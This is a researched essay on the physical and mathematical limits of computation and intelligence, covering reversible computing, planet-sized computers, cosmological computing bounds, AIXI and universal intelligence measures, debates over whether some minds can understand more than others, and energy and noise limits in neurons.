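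Tolpygo and colleagues also tested a ring that included devices designed for reversible logic. In that ring, moving a bit past one junction took at least 16 times *kT* ln 2. They think the bits moved unevenly and met energy barriers where the two kinds of circuit joined. These results are a necessary step towards a reversible computer, but they are a long way from one because neither ring performed any logic.

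Running a computer at low temperatures also saves less energy than it appears to, because refrigeration takes energy. Erasing a bit at 4 kelvins releases about 1/75 of the minimum heat at room temperature. A perfect refrigerator that passed this heat to a room at 300 kelvins would deliver 75 times as much heat there, which cancels the gain exactly, and real refrigerators do worse. Loss proposes a reversible gate that would lose about 125 times *kT* ln 2 at 4 kelvins, or 4.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Removing each joule of heat at that temperature takes roughly 330 joules, so the gate would use about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules in total. That would still be a hundredth of what he estimates for the best equivalent gate in ordinary silicon, but nobody has built the device. A computer in surroundings that are already cold, such as deep space, would need less refrigeration.

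### Trade-offs in a Jupiter brain

A Jupiter brain is a computer the size of a planet or larger. Sandberg worked out in 1999 how the demands on such a machine conflict. Packing its parts closely shortens the signal delays between them but makes the machine harder to cool. A cubic centimetre with 10¹² bits, each erased 10¹⁵ times per second at room temperature, would give off 2.8 million watts of heat and vaporise.

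Suppose a solid sphere of radius *r* produces *P* watts of heat in every cubic metre. It produces (4/3)π*r*³*P* in total, and it can radiate at most 4π*r*²σ*T*⁴ from its surface, where σ is a constant of nature, about 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Setting these equal gives the largest possible radius:

*r* = 3σ*T*⁴/*P*

If the parts fail above 600 kelvins and each cubic metre gives off one watt, the sphere can be at most 22 kilometres in radius. An Earth-sized sphere could give off only about 3.5 milliwatts per cubic metre. Builders could attach large radiators or spread the machine out, but signals would then have to travel further.

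Gravity also limits size. A solid diamond sphere would start to collapse under its own weight at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres. Halving the density doubles the maximum radius and quadruples the maximum mass, so a larger, less dense machine could contain more computing parts, but signals would take longer to cross it.

Wiring also takes up a larger share of a machine as the machine grows. Doubling the radius makes room for eight times as many parts, but it also doubles the length of the long-distance connections. If the pattern of connections stays the same, those connections take up 16 times as much space, so a very large machine would consist mostly of wiring.

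Sandberg's design for a cold Jupiter brain, which he calls Zeus, shows how this might look. It is a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the Earth's mass. Its processors are about 0.3 millimetres across, and each takes a step every trillionth of a second. They form a layer 1,350 metres thick on the surface, with the wiring inside. Although only one in a hundred connections is long, the connections fill about 2,200 times as much space as the processors. Sandberg counts 5 × 10³⁷ processors, but the layer has room for only about 5 × 10²⁸, so the total speed he estimates from his count is far too high.

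Zeus runs at 4 kelvins, where it can radiate about 10¹⁰ watts and erase 2.6 × 10³² bits per second. If each of its 5 × 10²⁸ processors takes one step per picosecond, the machine can erase only one bit for roughly every 200 million steps, so it would have to be almost entirely reversible. A hotter machine could erase more bits per second, because the heat it can radiate rises as *T*⁴ while the energy needed for each erasure rises only as *T*. But at high enough temperatures the extra errors would cancel the gain.

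Sandberg's second design, Uranos, is a swarm of solar collectors and computers around a Sun-like star, at the same distance as the Earth is from the Sun. Because it is spread out and has a whole star's energy, it could erase roughly 10⁴⁶ bits per second, tens of trillions of times as many as Zeus. Its size also means that communication between distant parts would be delayed by 660 seconds on average. He suggests that machines like Zeus could orbit outside the swarm and store information, while the swarm did the processing.

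The best distance from a star depends on whether the computer is on a planet or forms a shell around the star. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, calculated how much bit erasure starlight could power on a planet's surface. Closer to the star, each erasure takes more energy, but the extra light more than makes up for this. For a star like the Sun, the maximum is at only 1.25 times the star's radius, where the planet would be at about 3,670 kelvins. A shell that encloses the star catches all its light at any distance, so it can erase more bits far away, where it is colder. Sandberg calculated that the shell that could erase the most bits would be about 630 light-hours from the Sun. A signal would take more than seven weeks to cross it, and he regards it as impractical because of this delay and the amount of material it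 would need.

A third design, Chronos, goes to the other extreme and packs about 5 × 10³⁵ kilograms into a sphere of very dense matter with a radius of 100 kilometres. A mass that large would normally form a black hole at any radius below about 740,000 kilometres. Sandberg relies on rapid rotation to prevent this, but a sphere this small could not rotate fast enough even if its surface moved at the speed of light.

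### When is a large computer one mind?

Light takes about 43 milliseconds to cross a computer the size of the Earth. A part with a nanosecond cycle completes about 43 million steps in that time. If each step depended on a signal from the far side, the part could take only about 23 steps per second, and a faster part would not improve that rate.

Sandberg measures this problem by dividing the time a signal takes to cross the machine by the length of one cycle. In the human brain, a signal travelling at about 100 metres per second crosses about 10 centimetres in a millisecond. A nerve cell's cycle takes about as long, so the ratio is about 1. For the Earth-sized computer it is 43 million, and for Zeus about 40 billion. Making the parts faster raises the ratio just as making the machine larger does, because each part completes more cycles while a signal crosses the machine.

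The ratio doesn't settle whether the machine is one mind, because parts that rarely exchange information can tolerate long delays. A person acts as a whole over a few tenths of a second. Light travels 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second, so Sandberg estimates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could be about that wide before delays began to slow it down. An Earth-sized computer is well within this limit. But if the same mind ran a million times faster, it could be only about 30 metres wide.

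Suppose instead that a small region of the Earth-sized computer ran a human-like mind at a million times human speed. A message to the far side would take nearly 12 hours of that mind's time, and a reply would arrive almost a day after the message was sent. Minds in different regions could learn different things, reach different conclusions and act on them before they had time to confer. The machine would be more like a society whose members wrote to each other than like a single person.

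Sandberg gives a reason to think that a large mind could still be unified. The human brain has fast systems that handle much of perception and movement, and slower ones that intervene to direct them. People still feel that they have a single mind, and even that they consciously started actions which the faster systems began several hundred milliseconds earlier. A larger mind might have many such layers. The top layers would be very slow, but this might not matter much if the lower ones dealt with anything urgent.

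This conjecture suggests that the number of minds depends on the timescale. The Earth-sized computer could share a decision among all its parts in well under a second, so it could act as one agent over a minute, but over a millisecond its parts would have to act as many separate agents. The swarm around a star would go from many agents to one at a timescale somewhere between seconds and hours.

The delay also affects the machine's intelligence. Like Lloyd's litre-sized computer, the machine suits work that can be divided among its parts. On other problems, it may do no better than its fastest small region. Adding matter therefore raises the frontier, the best performance that physics allows, more for some tasks than for others.

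### How much computing could the universe do?

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, applied his limits on speed and memory in 2002 to everything that light could have reached us from since the Big Bang. Ignoring small numerical factors, the region has a volume of about *c*³*t*³, where *t* is the age of the universe. Multiplying by the energy density ρ*c*² gives its total energy, dividing by ħ gives its maximum number of operations per second, and multiplying by *t* once more gives the total so far:

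ρ*c*⁵*t*⁴/ħ

The observable universe has a density of about 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre and an age of about 10¹⁰ years, so it could have performed roughly 10¹²⁰ operations. It could store about 10⁹⁰ bits in matter and radiation. If gravity can also store information, the limit rises to about 10¹²⁰ bits, but confirming this would require a quantum theory of gravity.

The figure for operations is the maximum for a computer made from all the matter in the region. Lloyd also takes it as the minimum number of operations a quantum computer would need to simulate the region's history. For comparison, he generously estimated that all the computers people had built by the time he wrote had performed about 2 × 10³¹ operations. His calculation of the maximum again assumes that every operation takes a system to a fully distinguishable state, but Jordan showed that some quantum computers do not meet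 this assumption.

Lloyd's total covers the past, but Krauss and Starkman asked in *Universal Limits on Computation* how much computing anyone could do in the future. The universe's expansion is accelerating, and if this continues at a steady rate, space beyond a certain horizon will recede too fast for anything there to reach us. A civilisation could therefore gather only a finite amount of energy.

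They imagine a civilisation that sends out machines in all directions at almost the speed of light. The machines convert the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Only machines that stop less than halfway to the horizon can get a signal back, so the civilisation can draw on just an eighth of the volume inside the horizon. The expansion of the universe also stretches the returning light, and on average only an eighth of its energy survives. The civilisation therefore collects 1/64 of the energy of the matter inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. Allowing for the effect of today's matter on the expansion would roughly double this figure.

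The horizon also gives off faint radiation, at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins. A computer cannot stay colder than this without constantly using energy to cool itself. Dividing 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules by *kT* ln 2 at this temperature gives a limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. Computing with the matter where it lies and sending home only the results would achieve about a sixth as much, because the distant machines would have limited time before they lost contact.

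This is better understood as a limit on how many bits a civilisation could erase, although Krauss and Starkman present it as a limit on all the information it could process. They count *kT* ln 2 of energy for every bit processed, but a reversible computer can take many steps for each bit it erases. Errors would still end the computing eventually. Their result is close to Lloyd's 10¹²⁰, but Lloyd counts past operations and they count future bits, so neither result confirms the other.

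*Emergent biological principles and the computational properties of the universe* uses a different limit, the entropy of the horizon, which is about 10¹²² bits. Krauss and Starkman's total is roughly 200 times smaller because it counts only energy that someone could collect. Both figures assume that the dark energy behind the acceleration keeps a constant density. If it grew denser, the future total would be much smaller, and computing early would be better.

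### Waiting for a colder universe

Krauss and Starkman's total assumes the civilisation uses its energy when the universe is as cold as it will ever be. At today's background temperature of about 3 kelvins, the same energy would erase only about 10⁹⁰ bits. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that this difference might explain why we see no signs of alien civilisations. The oldest ones may have already collected the resources they want and gone dormant until the universe is colder. This is the aestivation hypothesis, named after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer.

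The background radiation will cool for about another 1.4 trillion years before it falls below the temperature of the cosmological horizon, 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins. Each joule will then be enough to erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. Converting the Earth's mass to energy would then power more computing than converting the mass of the whole observable universe would today.

For this to explain the empty sky, some civilisations must have developed long before ours, spread over large regions, learned to coordinate and become able to defend what they hold. At least some of them must be waiting without our noticing. Sandberg and colleagues argue that waiting could be hard to see. A star radiates only about 0.07 per cent of its mass as energy in its lifetime, so the sleepers could let stars burn without losing much. They would have more reason to prevent large stars from collapsing into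 black holes, which locks up matter that they might want. If the sleepers care about this, the hypothesis predicts fewer very massive stars than nature alone would produce.

The full gain would be very hard to achieve, because at 10⁻³⁰ kelvins a civilisation spread over a supercluster of galaxies would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate the heat from a single erasure. A more realistic option is to compute at 10⁻⁸ kelvins, the point at which quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors. The universe will be that cold in about 270 billion years. The civilisation would then use about as much power as one large power station produces and could run for 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years. It would get only about 300 million times as much computation from its energy as it would at 3 kelvins. If protons decay after 10³³ years, as some theories suggest, it would have to use its energy faster, which would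 keep it warmer and cut the gain to a factor of about 400,000.

Signals would take 326 million years to cross such a supercluster. Sandberg and colleagues think a civilisation's way of coping with this delay would depend on what it valued. A civilisation that wanted many separate happy lives could let every region run at its own speed, but one that wanted a single shared body of knowledge would have to wait for information from other regions to arrive.

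### Is there any reason to wait?

Bennett and colleagues reply that a civilisation does not yet gain anything by waiting. To erase bits, it needs negentropy rather than energy as such. Negentropy is the difference between a system's entropy and the most entropy it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of memory, whatever the temperature of the background radiation. They argue that Sandberg and colleagues wrongly assumed that the entropy from erasures has to go into that radiation.

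An engine running between two bodies at different temperatures can power the erasing of bits and push the resulting entropy into the colder body. This continues until both reach the same temperature, and the number of bits erased equals the negentropy the bodies had at the start. No heat goes into the sky, so the sky's temperature makes no difference. The universe is full of such pairs, since stars are hot and planets are cold, and a civilisation could use them now without giving up anything later.

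Waiting becomes worthwhile once everything within reach has the same temperature. The only remaining difference is then between this matter and the cooling sky. For a body at temperature *T*ᵣ and a sky at the lower temperature *T*, the number of bits that the civilisation can erase is proportional to

*T*ᵣ/*T* − 1 − ln(*T*ᵣ/*T*)

This is about 0.31 if it waits until the sky is at half the body's temperature, and about 94 if it waits until the sky is at a hundredth. A civilisation that used each small drop in temperature as it came would get almost nothing. Each time the size of the steps is halved, their number doubles but the yield of each falls to a quarter, so the total halves.

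Even then, rather than wait, the civilisation would do better to build a large insulated box, trap some of today's background radiation in it and use this as a new cold body. It could repeat this for as long as it could find matter to make boxes. It would not have to release entropy into the open sky, or care how cold the sky was, until it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every difference in temperature.

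The thermodynamics of this reply seem right, and they remove the main reason for aestivation, though a civilisation might still have other reasons to wait. Bennett and colleagues also warn that their model assumes the sky can absorb unlimited heat, and that a more realistic model might undermine both sides of the argument. But if they are right, a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should be expanding now, because matter it does not control is constantly losing negentropy.

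## Does a limit on computation set a limit on intelligence?

For a given machine and measure of intelligence, a limit on computation sets a limit on intelligence. A machine of fixed size can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the highest score. But this argument does not establish how high that score is or which program achieves it. The result also depends on the measure, because an agent that ranks first by one measure can rank almost last by another.

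### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, use chess to explain the finite case. A personal computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has 2²⁶ bits, so it can hold 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of these programs cannot play legal chess, but each would get some average score in tournament games against a given group of grandmasters. Because the number of programs is finite, at least one gets the highest score. Such a program is bounded-optimal, meaning that no program does better on that machine in those conditions.

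Bounded optimality is less demanding than perfect play. A perfect player would always find the best move in time, which no program on that computer can do. A program that searched every possible continuation might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would lose on the clock.

In another of their examples, a program has to answer before a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. It can use three procedures, which take two, five and seven seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The seven-second procedure gives the best answer, but if the program runs only that one, it finishes in time only 30 per cent of the time and scores 0.21 on average. Running only the five-second procedure scores 0.25, as does running all three, fastest first, and no other order does better. So there is a definite best score, but several programs achieve it, and none of them ever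 gives the 0.7 answer.

The same reasoning applies to any lump of matter in a fixed volume, because it has only finitely many distinguishable states. A quantum computer could start in infinitely many superpositions of those states, but its average score would still have a maximum. A program might improve itself by rewriting its own code or building a larger computer, but each starting program would still have one average score, and one of those scores would be the highest.

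Trying every program to find the best one is hopeless, because even the programs that fit in 400 bits of memory outnumber the roughly 10¹²⁰ operations that Lloyd calculated for the whole history of the observable universe. A proof might make the search unnecessary, if a mind could find one. The argument for a ceiling holds whether the best program is slightly or vastly better than existing ones.

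A larger machine's best possible score is at least as high as that of a smaller machine with the same speed, because the larger machine can leave its extra memory unused. But more hardware does not always raise the best possible score. Once a machine is big enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, making it bigger cannot improve its play.

### A score for every agent

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposed a measure broad enough to compare any two agents. An agent takes actions, and its environment responds with observations and rewards, which are numbers that measure how well the agent is doing. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land and wins a dollar if it is right. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, it does better if it notices the bias and changes its guess. The same framework can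 describe a game of chess or a scientific problem.

The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, including those with chance events. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose rewards never total more than 1, so that the total is finite and they do not have to choose how much a later reward should count.

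*K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. This length depends on which universal computer runs the program, so the theory has to choose one as its reference machine. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

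Legg and Hutter base this weighting on Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the evidence is preferable. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the first four numbers just as well but gives 58 next. 10 is the right answer on an intelligence test because it follows from a simpler rule.

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, would score lower than a crude program that only records which action brought the most reward after each observation, because that program could exploit simple patterns in many environments.

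AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, considers every computable environment it might be in. It starts by giving each environment its weight from the formula, then adjusts the weights as observations come in. Before each action, it considers every possible future and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable because no program can compute *K* for every environment.

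Even AIXI, which has the best average performance over all environments, would not succeed in every one, and in some it could do worse than a far less intelligent player. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Saying "yes" wins the note and saying "no" loses it, so after a few rounds any intelligent player always says yes. But the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A dim player who has not noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

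Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that ordinary programs can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. For example, a program could contain a list of what AIXI would do for the first million steps, and very distant rewards hardly count in their version of the measure. Such a list exists, though there is no general method for working it out. So if programs can be any length, there is no best one, because another always comes closer to AIXI. A best program exists only when something limits its size, as physics does for a given amount of matter.

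Legg and Hutter deliberately leave resources out of their definition of intelligence. They write that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. AIXI's score is therefore a mathematical upper bound, higher than any real quantity of matter could achieve.

AIXI also cannot treat itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. Genewein and colleagues report that a recent extension of the theory deals with this problem and allows for worlds that contain other agents of the same kind.

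### How the reference machine changes the ranking

The same environment can have a short description on one reference machine and a long one on another. Any universal computer can imitate any other by running a translation program, so changing the machine lengthens a description by at most the length of that program. But 100 extra bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. An agent that only predicts what comes next makes a limited number of mistakes before the evidence corrects bad weights, but an agent that acts may never collect that evidence.

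Leike and Hutter describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a particular policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, but gives no reward ever again once the agent does anything else. The policy can be any computable one, however foolish. They choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short description, so AIXI starts out assigning it a high probability. AIXI will then follow the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It never learns that deviating would go unpunished, because while it follows the policy it sees the same things either way. AIXI could get stuck predicting only one bit in three correctly, when random guessing would get half right.

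This version of AIXI can score almost as badly as any agent could when measured with the original reference machine. The original AIXI can also score badly if the measure changes instead, so that nearly all the weight goes to an environment in which AIXI's first action forfeits all reward forever and any other first action earns full reward. AIXI then scores close to 0, while agents that start differently score close to 1. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some choice of reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score.

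These reference machines are obviously contrived, which is a natural reason to want to exclude them. Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that changing the machine can change the ranking. They proposed allowing only simple machines, and expected the choice among these to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Markus Müller tried to identify the most natural machines mathematically, by finding which ones others can most easily imitate, but proved that the calculation he needed has no solution.

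Requiring the translation programs to be short does not solve the problem. A contrived machine that makes AIXI obey unless it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward can imitate the original machine with only about ten extra bits. The original machine needs more bits to imitate the contrived one, so a strict limit in both directions would exclude many of these cases, but someone would still have to choose the original machine.

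One way to rank agents without weights is by Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy meets this standard, so meeting it does not distinguish AIXI from other agents, though it was once a reason to regard AIXI as the best possible agent.

The proof is by contradiction. If some policy, A, were not Pareto optimal, a rival, B, would do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies would then have to respond differently to some sequence of events. One can construct an environment that reproduces this sequence, then gives full reward for ever if the agent responds as A does and none otherwise. B does worse than A in this environment, which contradicts the assumption that B never does worse. A computer could simulate the environment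 even if A were uncomputable, because the program needs to include only one finite sequence and A's response to it.

To be certain it had reached the top, a civilisation would have to meet four conditions. The first is a settled measure of intelligence, and these results show that mathematics alone does not provide one. "The most intelligent" may have no single meaning until someone chooses how much weight to give each environment. Not every comparison is arbitrary, however. Legg and Hutter found that natural choices of reference machine had little effect on the ranking of their simple agents. But the agents nearest the top could have such similar scores that a small change in the weights would reverse their order.

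### Looking for an objective standard

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reject the weighting altogether. They say they know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They accept that simplicity can be useful in an algorithm, but point out that simple and complex things coexist throughout nature.

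Even people who agreed on the environments could rank agents differently. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 in one environment and 0.1 in another, while agent B scores 0.5 and 0.4. If the two environments are equally likely, A has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.45. But a cautious judge would prefer B, whose worst score is 0.4 against A's 0.1. Dominitz and Manski explain that decision theory treats both approaches as reasonable and neither as more intelligent.

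Weak asymptotic optimality is one standard that does not depend on the reference machine. An agent meets it if, in every computable environment, the average gap between its performance and the best it could do from its current position shrinks to zero over time. AIXI fails this test, while BayesExp, an agent that explores more, passes. But Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can pass by walking into a trap where it can never get much reward again, because it is then doing as well as its position allows. BayesExp must also take actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose it a great deal of reward. So even if the standard is objective, it does not identify the most intelligent agent.

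Bennett (2023) argues in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* that it is a mistake to treat software as a mind separate from the hardware that runs it, much as Descartes separated mind from body. What a program does depends on the machine that interprets it, so no claim about the program alone can be objective. Bennett instead treats the mind as part of its environment. In this account, a task is a set of situations and the correct responses to them, and a policy is a constraint on responses.

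He then recommends that an agent learning from a few examples choose the weakest policy that fits them, meaning the one that rules out the least. Someone who has watched a few left-handed people open a door could learn "pull the handle" or "pull the handle with your left hand". Both fit the examples, but "pull the handle" rules out less and is more likely to work elsewhere. Bennett has proved that if all tasks are equally likely, the weakest correct policy is the most likely to carry over to a new task. He gets his upper bound on intelligence by choosing the physical system that allows the weakest correct policies, and then the weakest of those policies. He needs no reference machine, because weakness depends on what a policy does and not on how long its description is.

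But treating all tasks as equally likely is also a choice of weights. Bennett defends it by arguing that any other choice would treat the environment as if it preferred some goals. Equal weighting seems no better supported than a preference for simplicity. Animals need to find food far more often than they need to solve most tasks one could define. The number of tasks also depends on how finely one divides the possible situations, so "equally likely" can mean different things.

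Bennett's bound also assumes that intelligence is the ability to generalise efficiently, which is closer to Chollet's definition than to Legg and Hutter's. He accepts that no real system can reach the bound, because reaching it requires representing every possible distinction, and a real system can represent only finitely many. His work gives an objective answer to someone who already accepts his definition and his assumption about tasks, but it gives others no reason to accept them.

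### Limits set by the task

For some tasks, the choice of measure hardly matters, because the task itself limits how well anyone can do. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give two reasons why a task may leave little room to improve on human performance. It may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or so hard that even a superintelligence could not do it well.

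Predicting a chaotic system is hard because small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially. After about ten days, weather forecasts are less accurate than past averages for the same place. If errors doubled every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by only ten days. Quantum mechanics also rules out perfectly precise measurements, so no amount of intelligence could extend a forecast indefinitely.

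Heninger and Johnson add that the statistics of a chaotic system are sometimes predictable even when individual events are not, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. A limit on prediction does not always prevent someone from achieving a goal. For example, people can stay dry by carrying an umbrella even though nobody can forecast rain a month ahead.

Dominitz and Manski can calculate exactly how much missing data limit what we can learn from a survey. Suppose 67 per cent of people respond to a yes-or-no survey, which is about the response rate of the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey, in July 2025. If 60 per cent of those who respond say yes, they are 40 per cent of everyone asked. The 33 per cent who did not respond might all have said no or all have said yes, so the true figure could be anywhere from 40 to 73 per cent. Asking a million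 more people would not narrow this range unless a larger share of them responded.

An assumption can narrow the range. If the share of yes answers among the people who did not respond is within ten percentage points of the share among those who did, the true figure is between 57 and 63 per cent. But stronger assumptions are harder to believe. Medicine has a similar problem, because nobody can observe how a patient who took one drug would have done on another. Random assignment helps, but some patients drop out of trials or do not take the treatment they were assigned.

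Dominitz and Manski see no sign that the present approach to AI will produce machines that handle missing data better than people do. This prediction is much less certain than the calculation. No mind can learn more from the survey answers than they contain, but a more intelligent one might find a better reason to believe an assumption, or think of checking tax records, and the added data would change the limit.

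Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply even to a superintelligence. The table's last column, which is not part of their list, is an assessment of whether more computing power would help.

| Kind of limit | Example | Would more computing power help? |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Signals cannot travel faster than light | No, because physics also limits the computing power |
| Real time | Experiments on living things take time | Only where a simulation can replace the experiment |
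| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time, energy and materials | Only by improving the design or the method |
| Ignorance | Measurements are never perfectly precise | Only by making better use of the measurements |
| Complexity | Some problems seem to need an enormous number of steps | Yes, but often very little |
| Logic | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop | No |

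Genewein and colleagues warn that such limits rarely show whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing. Limits on complexity, for example, often concern the hardest cases of a problem, while approximate methods may work well on the cases people care about.

When the best possible performance at a task is easy to reach, many minds may be equally good at it. A child who plays noughts and crosses perfectly is as good at the game as a perfect player with the computing power of a galaxy.

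### Can some minds understand things that others cannot?

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. If he is right, minds may differ in kind as well as in speed and memory, and a mind that seemed to have reached the limit of intelligence might be unable to conceive of what it was missing.

The physicist David Deutsch rejects this in *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage that the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes. He argues that if brains are too slow or have too little memory, people can use computers to help, as they have used pencil and paper for centuries. Deutsch conjectures that humans are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained. He draws on the universality of computation, the fact that one universal computer can run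 any program that another can, given enough time and memory.

The weak point in Deutsch's argument is the step from computing to explaining. A computer can run a program that someone else has written, but an explainer has to come up with the explanation. In a reply to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a reader remembers knowing enough arithmetic in kindergarten to learn every basic operation that a computer performs. With enough patience, that child could have carried out any calculation in quantum theory by hand without knowing what it was for. Being able to perform every step is therefore not enough for understanding. Deutsch also needs the claim that a mind that can explain some things can in principle explain everything, which the universality of computers does not prove.

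An interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast challenged Deutsch with a US literacy survey in which more than a fifth of adults were at the lowest level. People at that level cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip, and the interviewer doubted that all of them could explain quantum computing. Deutsch distinguished the brain's hardware from its software, and said that some people with brain damage would need better hardware to run the necessary program. His answer is coherent, but it makes the conjecture hard to test, because if every other failure to understand counts as missing software, no observation of a healthy person could refute it.

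Even if Deutsch is right, "enough time and memory" allows for enormous differences. A person doing one step of a calculation every second without stopping would need about three billion years to do 10¹⁷ steps. The fastest supercomputers do that many in less than a second. Two universal explainers could therefore in principle understand the same things, even if one took an afternoon to understand something that would take the other longer than the lifetime of its star. On any measure that takes time into account, the faster one would be far more intelligent.

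The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Limits of Intelligence*, argues that some minds cannot know some truths. Drawing on Thomas Nagel's work, he suggests that a mind can know what an experience is like only if its own experiences are similar. People could learn everything about a bat's brain and still not know what it is like to find their way by echoes, and thinking harder would not help. McGinn accepts that someone could overcome this limit by acquiring the bat's kind of experience. He also doubts how far the argument extends, since it is unclear whether knowing about morality or space requires the knower to resemble what is known.

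This example refutes Deutsch only if knowing what an experience is like counts as being able to explain something. Deutsch could say that a complete theory of echolocation leaves nothing unexplained, even if the theorist has never experienced it. McGinn could reply that the theorist still lacks knowledge that every bat has. They could agree about everything people and bats can do and still disagree about what counts as understanding.

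McGinn also argues that intelligence has a maximum because reality is finite. He compares reality to draughts, where there is a limit to how good a player can get, and speculates that humans are about nine-tenths of the way to the maximum. Both he and Deutsch deny that humans could be as far below some other mind as chimpanzees are below us. McGinn denies it because he thinks there is not much left to understand, and Deutsch because he thinks human understanding has no limit.

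The comparison with draughts fails for many subjects, because knowing the rules is different from knowing what follows from them, and a finite set of rules can have more consequences than any mind could ever work out. McGinn doubts that even vastly superior aliens would be much better than people at chess, but ordinary computers already beat every human player. He also thinks there is only so much logic to know. Yet mathematicians knew the rules of logic for generations without being able to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force, a proof that Genewein and colleagues say AI produced in 2026.

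McGinn's argument about bats also makes the highest intelligence harder to identify. If knowing what experiences are like is part of intelligence, a mind that had never sensed the world by echoes would lack something a bat has, however much better it was at everything else. Two advanced minds with different senses could each know things the other could not, and ranking them would require deciding how much each kind of knowledge was worth.

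## How far are brains and machines from the limits?

Parts of the human brain are close to the limits of what neurons can do, but other physical systems could do far better. Computer chips use several million times the minimum energy that physics allows for each step. By one estimate, engineers could increase effective compute by 23 orders of magnitude using only the energy available on Earth, although some of the inputs to that estimate are little more than guesses. Progress could stop long before reaching any of these limits.

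### Noise, energy and wiring in the brain

A neuron sends electrical pulses to other neurons along a fibre called an axon. With thinner axons, a brain could fit more connections into the same space. But the pulses depend on ion channels, protein valves in the axon's wall that let charged atoms through, and heat sometimes opens these valves at random. One random opening can set off a false pulse in a very thin axon, though it makes little difference in a thick axon with many channels.

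Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, simulated this noise and report that it causes enough false pulses to disrupt communication in axons less than about 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres wide. Some real axons that carry pain signals are not much wider, at 0.1 to 0.2 micrometres, and those that make local connections in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, average 0.3. In a simulated axon 0.2 micrometres wide, about one false pulse appeared each second, and random delays blurred the timing of the real ones. A pulse carried about 3.5 bits at the start of the axon and 2.6 bits two millimetres further on.

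These results come from models because such thin axons are hard to measure directly, but the lower limit fits the sizes anatomists have found across species. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin gives a higher threshold of 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres, which would rule out some axons that exist.

Reducing the noise takes energy. Laughlin explains that a stiffer channel would open by accident less often, but the neuron would need more energy to open it in response to a signal. Adding channels also helps, but *Homeostatic regulation of neuronal function* points out that a neuron needs four times as many to double its signal-to-noise ratio. The simulations in *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* suggest that a cell body less than 2 micrometres wide would fire about 30 false pulses a second and would not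 have room for the mitochondria needed to power them.

A larger brain could hold more neurons, but its signals would have further to travel. Doubling an axon's width makes its signals only about 40 per cent faster and doubles its energy use. Wiring also takes up a larger share of the space as brains grow, as it does in Sandberg's planet-sized computers. If the bundle of axons between the brain's two halves grew enough to keep them as well connected as before, with no extra delay, it would push them so far apart that the benefit would disappear.

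Primates partly avoid this problem because most of their neurons stay small as their brains grow. Scientific American reports that a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a 45-kilogram brain, whereas a human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms. Even so, the human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses 20 per cent of its energy at rest. Communication accounts for 80 per cent of the cortex's energy use.

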